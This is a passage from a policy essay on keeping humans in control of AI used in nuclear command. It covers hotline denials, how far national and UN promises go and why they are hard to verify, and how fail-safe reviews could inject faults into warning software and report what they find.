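Leaders have used hotlines to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", according to Miller. Jimmy Carter claimed to have used the link for his toughest message as president, about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An attacker could also send reassuring lies to gain time.

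Bayes' rule can put rough numbers on the earlier point that a denial proves little without action the victim can check. In this illustration, B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A ordered the intrusion. The chance that A would send a denial within 20 minutes is 90 per cent if it is innocent and 60 per cent if it is guilty. The chance that A would also take a step B could check, such as cutting off the agents and handing over the passwords, is 80 per cent if it is innocent and only 10 per cent if it is guilty.

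| What B receives | Chance that A ordered the intrusion |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| A denial | 73% |
| A denial with a step that B can check | 25% |
| Silence after 20 minutes | 94% |

A government that receives a message through the channel should treat it as a reason to check something, or to wait if its forces can survive waiting. It should never dismiss sensor data because of a message alone. If the receiver follows this rule, a lie sent through the channel would gain an attacker little.

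The last row shows a less obvious danger. Once both sides expect prompt notices, silence looks like guilt, even if the cause is a broken cable or a sleeping official. An unreliable channel can therefore be worse than none, because silence would have meant almost nothing before the channel existed. Both sides should send test messages every day (Washington and Moscow test their link regularly) and agree beforehand on a backup route.

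Tests cannot ensure that a minister will answer, but governments can design the channel to deliver messages even if no one replies. A duty office could automatically confirm receipt and pass the text to the leader's staff, so the sender would at least know it had arrived. Written messages also help because a leader who does not want to be seen talking to an opponent can still read one. Wei refused Austin's call in 2023, but he would still have learned the contents of a short text if his staff had put it in front of him. The governments could also agree to keep the channel open when they suspend other military talks, though nothing would force either to honor the agreement.

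Fast communication may sometimes do harm. Miller notes that a direct exchange between leaders can exclude officials who know more about the situation, and that ambiguity can help an opponent back down without losing face. A fixed first notice from a duty officer reduces both problems. It passes on facts that need no negotiation, so the leaders can take more time over matters that do.

Even a short notice can leak secrets, such as that a company has an agent able to break into a military network, or that a state's sensors can detect a certain kind of intrusion. Triolo thinks the AI channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The sample message limits the damage by describing what the agents did in B's systems but not how they did it. B could eventually find much of the disclosed information for itself.

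Passwords are an exception, because a list of stolen passwords shows B exactly how far the intruders got, but anyone who intercepted the list could use it. A should send them in a separate message under a separate key, and B should change them as soon as the message arrives. A's intelligence services may object that the disclosure closes a route into B's systems that they would have liked to use themselves, but A has to accept that loss if it wants B to believe its denial.

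## Checking that a state keeps humans in control

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is hard to check, partly because governments have promised different things.

### Who has promised what

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Herbert Lin quotes this promise in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* and also gives national versions from that year, in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" and Britain promised "human political control" at all times.

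"Informing" is the most important word in the joint promise because it should extend human control to the warnings and advice a leader receives, as well as the order. But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and Su and colleagues found that no state had fully spelled out which actions those are.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement covers only that decision, so software could still read the sensors, declare that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice.

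In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision is a statement of policy rather than a ban, and it focuses on carrying out a decision, not on the information used to make it.

In its December 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. Such resolutions are generally not legally binding, but they can help establish norms (Arab News, *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*).

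Speaking for India, member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times (2026).

A month later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes no written text. This understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", and Bessent's wording implies that the software makes the decisions. He was speaking on television, so the exact words may not mean much.

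The most recent appeal came from 75 states without nuclear weapons. At a conference reviewing the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, they called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under full human control, and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

| Promise or demand | Covers warnings and advice? | Covers the decision? | Covers carrying it out? | Legal force |
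|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Political statement |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Political statement |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Not directly | Assumes that the president decides | Yes | Statement of policy in a statute |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Generally not binding |
| India, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Political statement |
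| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, for "major" military action | Unclear | An official's spoken account |
| Call by 75 states, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for the states that have the weapons |

### Why nuclear-armed states did not support the UN resolution

Mexico proposed the resolution, and 118 states voted for it, none of them nuclear-armed. The nine states that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan were among the 44 that abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

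That does not mean they want machines to launch the weapons. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered on behalf of Britain and the United States, the three governments repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word. They objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. The objection is partly fair, because the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament and reducing risk but none for operating a nuclear force, such as fewer false alarms. But the resolution would also have pressed them to explain how they keep their promise, which they had not done in detail. France and Britain did not oppose a broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day, so they were not against discussing the subject at the UN.

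Russia gave its own reasons on 30 October 2025, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record. Its delegate called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and said any commitment would therefore be speculative and open to different readings. Russia also wanted nuclear-armed states to hold most of the discussion among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. At the same meeting, North Korea and Israel explained other votes but not this one.

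Some states that did not vote against the resolution also criticised it. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan explained that it had abstained because AI's risks needed to be balanced against its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought that the text ignored what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about next steps. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over nuclear-weapon states that opposed it anyway. Mexico had stressed that the resolution created no new process or mechanism. The lack of one made the resolution easier to support but left nobody responsible for checking whether states complied.

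The three-way summit in Shenzhen could have brought Russia into a shared promise. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks. Its other main points are UN reform, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. It mentions neither AI nor human control, so the understanding Bessent described seems to cover only two of the three countries.

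### Why such promises are hard to verify

Cold War inspectors mostly counted things they could see. Satellites can photograph a submarine under construction or a new missile silo, and they can observe missile tests. Lin argues that work on AI has no comparable visible signs, because most of it has civilian purposes and takes place indoors. Site visits would not help much, because an inspector would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined state could easily disguise its purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". States would also have to give up potentially useful capabilities in return for promises they could not check.

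Machine learning also makes checking harder, because even an inspector with a complete copy of a model would see mainly a huge set of numbers and could not tell from them how the model would react to an unfamiliar warning.

Software is also easy to change, so a state could pass an inspection and install another version the next day. Suppose, for illustration, that a command network has 250 systems, one of which contains a forbidden model. If inspectors examine 25 systems a year, chosen at random, and recognise the model half the time they see it, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it in any year. Over ten years the chance rises to about 40 per cent. It would be lower if the state had enough notice to remove the model before an inspection.

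Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to verification. Inspecting warning software would reveal what a state's sensors can detect and which signals raise an alarm. An enemy who knew this could hide a real attack or provoke a false warning. An inspection thorough enough to convince a rival could therefore make the system less safe.

An inspector could also confirm that a human is in the loop without establishing that the human is in control. Lin imagines software that handles every step from the satellite data to a confident recommendation. A leader with nothing else to go on would still count as a human in the loop. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, making a similar point about early warning and reconnaissance. He said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually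 really losing control".

Outsiders may be able to establish little about whether a state keeps humans in control. For example, more than forty years after the first tests of the Soviet Perimeter system, former insiders still contradict each other about whether it ever had an automatic trigger.

### Declarations, definitions and demonstrations

Governments could still make their promises more precise. A detailed declaration gives a country's own parliament, officers and auditors something to hold the government to, even though declarations are easy to make and a state that had secretly automated its launch system would publish one too. For example, a state could declare that no model's output can raise its alert level unless an officer has seen the raw sensor data. Someone inside the system would notice if that stopped being true, but would be unlikely to notice a breach of "human control",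 because almost any arrangement fits the phrase.

Su and colleagues recommend that states agree on definitions and then back them with safety standards, reliability tests and oversight. They suggest starting with small goals that states can reach soon. Russia is right that the key terms lack an agreed meaning, but in talks on autonomous conventional weapons it has argued against any notion of "meaningful" control and against discussing forms and degrees of human involvement. Reaching a definition that Russia accepts could take a very long time. Western governments also differ. In the same talks, Britain said that human involvement would vary with the weapon and its use, while the United States preferred to discuss whether machines carry out their commanders' intentions.

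A UN report on those talks lists what states think operators need, such as enough information about the system and its surroundings, and the ability to limit what it may do, change its mission and switch it off. A nuclear version could set three requirements, each easier to test than "control": that leaders have evidence that did not pass through the model, that they can refuse its advice, and that staff can carry on without it.

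A state could go beyond a definition by inviting foreign officers to a training centre and showing them that a missile stays locked until two people turn their keys. Lin's objection is weaker here, because it takes longer to replace a physical lock than to change a program. But the officers would see only one site on one day, and they would learn nothing about the warnings that lead people to turn the keys.

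A state could also publish a digital fingerprint of its software, a short string of characters calculated from the code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the code from it. In a later dispute, the state could prove to a trusted auditor that a program was the one it had registered, but not that the command centre had been running it.

Lin's argument is strongest against agreements to give up an advantage, such as AI that helps to find enemy submarines, because each side would gain by cheating. It is somewhat weaker against agreements to keep humans in control, because a state that secretly automated its launch decisions would expose itself to its own software's mistakes. That gives the state a reason to keep its promise even if nobody is checking. The reason may not be enough for leaders who expect an enemy to kill them or cut their communications first.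 In the crisis game described earlier, some teams with vulnerable command systems chose automation for themselves.

Talks may still be useful. Geiss said that all five major nuclear powers, including Russia, had helped pay for a new UN centre on AI and security. But Lin advises states to rely mainly on restraint in their own use of AI, which leaves open who would check that they are restraining themselves.

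### The fail-safe review

A state can begin a fail-safe review of its own nuclear systems without negotiating with a rival or revealing secrets to it. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the most recent American review. NTI worked with Congress, which ordered the independent review in 2022. The reviewers finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. NTI's account doesn't include the findings or mention whether the reviewers looked at AI, so the public cannot tell from it whether the review made anything safer.

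In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of reviews that cover AI. It argued that AI may undermine three assumptions that past reviewers could make: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. It also warned that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of specialist, and the AI specialists would need access to some of the state's most sensitive secrets.

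Because a state would run its own review, its officials might choose friendly reviewers, leave out problematic systems or ignore the results. The review can still be useful even if rivals distrust it, because a fault that is found and fixed can no longer cause a launch. NTI has held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Those countries' interest is encouraging, though attending a workshop is a much smaller step than opening a command system to independent reviewers.

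### How to carry out a review

Reviewers should start by mapping every automated input to a nuclear decision. The best way is to work backwards from what the leader sees and hears, asking who wrote each sentence of the briefing, what was on that person's screen, and which programs had sorted or changed the data before it got there. An official list of AI systems is not enough, because it might leave out an ordinary chatbot like the one behind the false report on the Chinese ship.

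The reviewers then find the default at each point on the map by asking what happens if the input stops, arrives late or makes no sense. They have to get the answer from the equipment as well as the manual. The table shows part of an invented map.

| Point in the chain | What the software does | Safe default if it fails | Fault to inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite ground station | Removes heat signals that it takes for fires or sunlight | Pass all signals to an officer | A launch unlike those in its training data |
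| Message processor | Sends missile counts to other command posts | Show "no data", never the last count | Corrupted digits, or a power cut halfway through a message |
| Combined warning display | Merges satellite and radar data into one score | Show each sensor's own reading | The same false missile track in both feeds |
| Intelligence summary | Condenses hundreds of reports | Give analysts the originals | One forged report that arrives by four routes |
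| Briefing on options | Ranks prepared responses | Use the printed book of options | Two assessments that contradict each other |

Next, the reviewers inject these faults into a copy of the system that is disconnected from the live network. They can test single faults thoroughly, but not combinations. A network of 250 systems has 250 possible single failures and 31,125 possible pairs. At four tests a day, a fully crewed team would need about two months to test the single failures and about 21 years to test the pairs. Reviewers therefore have to choose the pairs most likely to fail together, such as systems that share a supplier, a power source, a data link or a model, which is also how they would look for common-cause failures. They will miss some, because engineers had not thought to look for the faults that surprised them in 1980 and 2010.

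Once reviewers know how the equipment fails, they can use the drills with planted false warnings described earlier to test whether crews notice. The fault tests make these drills more realistic, because crews can face errors that the system really produces instead of invented ones.

Reviewers also need to know which version of each model is running, who can change it, whether it contacts any computer outside the network, and what staff would do if the supplier withdrew it. Updates can quickly make a review out of date. Suppose that a command network contains 40 pieces of software, that each receives an update every month, and that each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling a safeguard without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one safeguard has been disabled is about 38 per cent after one year and about 91 per cent after five. A review every five years would be too rare, so engineers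 should repeat the relevant tests after each important change. The state could instead freeze the software, but then it would miss security fixes.

Finally, the reviewers must report to someone who can stop a deployment and who does not run the programme. Otherwise, officials can order more studies and change nothing, as they first did after Sandia's review of weapon safety in the 1970s. Like the weapons themselves, a new system should be off by default, and it should stay off until the reviewers explicitly approve it. A leader who overrules them should have to do so in writing and give reasons.

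Systems already in use need a different rule, because switching off a warning network during a crisis could leave the state unable to detect an attack. The reviewers could set a deadline for repairs and require a safeguard until then, such as a second officer who watches only the raw sensor data.

In the United States, Congress could enforce such rules by withholding money from a programme that failed its review. This would be slow, and members who receive only a briefing may not know enough to ask for the money to be withheld. A president could give an independent official the power to act faster, but a later president could revoke that power.

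### What an outsider can learn

A state could publish a useful summary without revealing much. Outsiders would learn something from each item in the table, but each would leave an important question unanswered.

| Published item | What it helps to show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the review and who appointed them | Whether the reviewers depended on the people they were judging | Whether officials put pressure on them in private |
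| Which kinds of system it covered | Whether the reviewers looked at intelligence and planning tools | Software that staff use without permission |
| How many serious faults it found, and how many are fixed | Whether anyone acts on the results | What the faults were, and which ones the reviewers missed |
| The default for each kind of failure | What the state has committed itself to | Whether the equipment still works that way after the latest update |
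| How often crews rejected planted false warnings | Whether human approval adds a check in training | What the same people would do in a real crisis |

Publishing how often crews reject false warnings might help an enemy. If crews reject only half of them, an enemy might decide that deception is worth trying. A state could instead publish only whether crews met a standard set in advance, though outsiders would then have to trust the state's standard.

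The United States has published sensitive information of this kind before. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report on false alarms contained embarrassing details, which made it more believable. A first review that listed no faults in hundreds of connected systems would be hard to believe.

Outsiders would learn more from repeated summaries than from a single one. If a state reported 40 serious faults in one year, with 12 of them still unresolved the next and 3 the year after, outsiders could ask about the last three. They could also compare the summaries with budget requests, contracts, audits and accidents. A contract for software that merges warning data would raise questions about a summary that mentioned no such system.

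None of this would let a rival confirm that a person will have a real choice during a false alarm. The rival could not inspect the software running at the time or know how much the officers relied on it. Even the state's own reviewers could not be sure what its leader would do with six minutes to decide.
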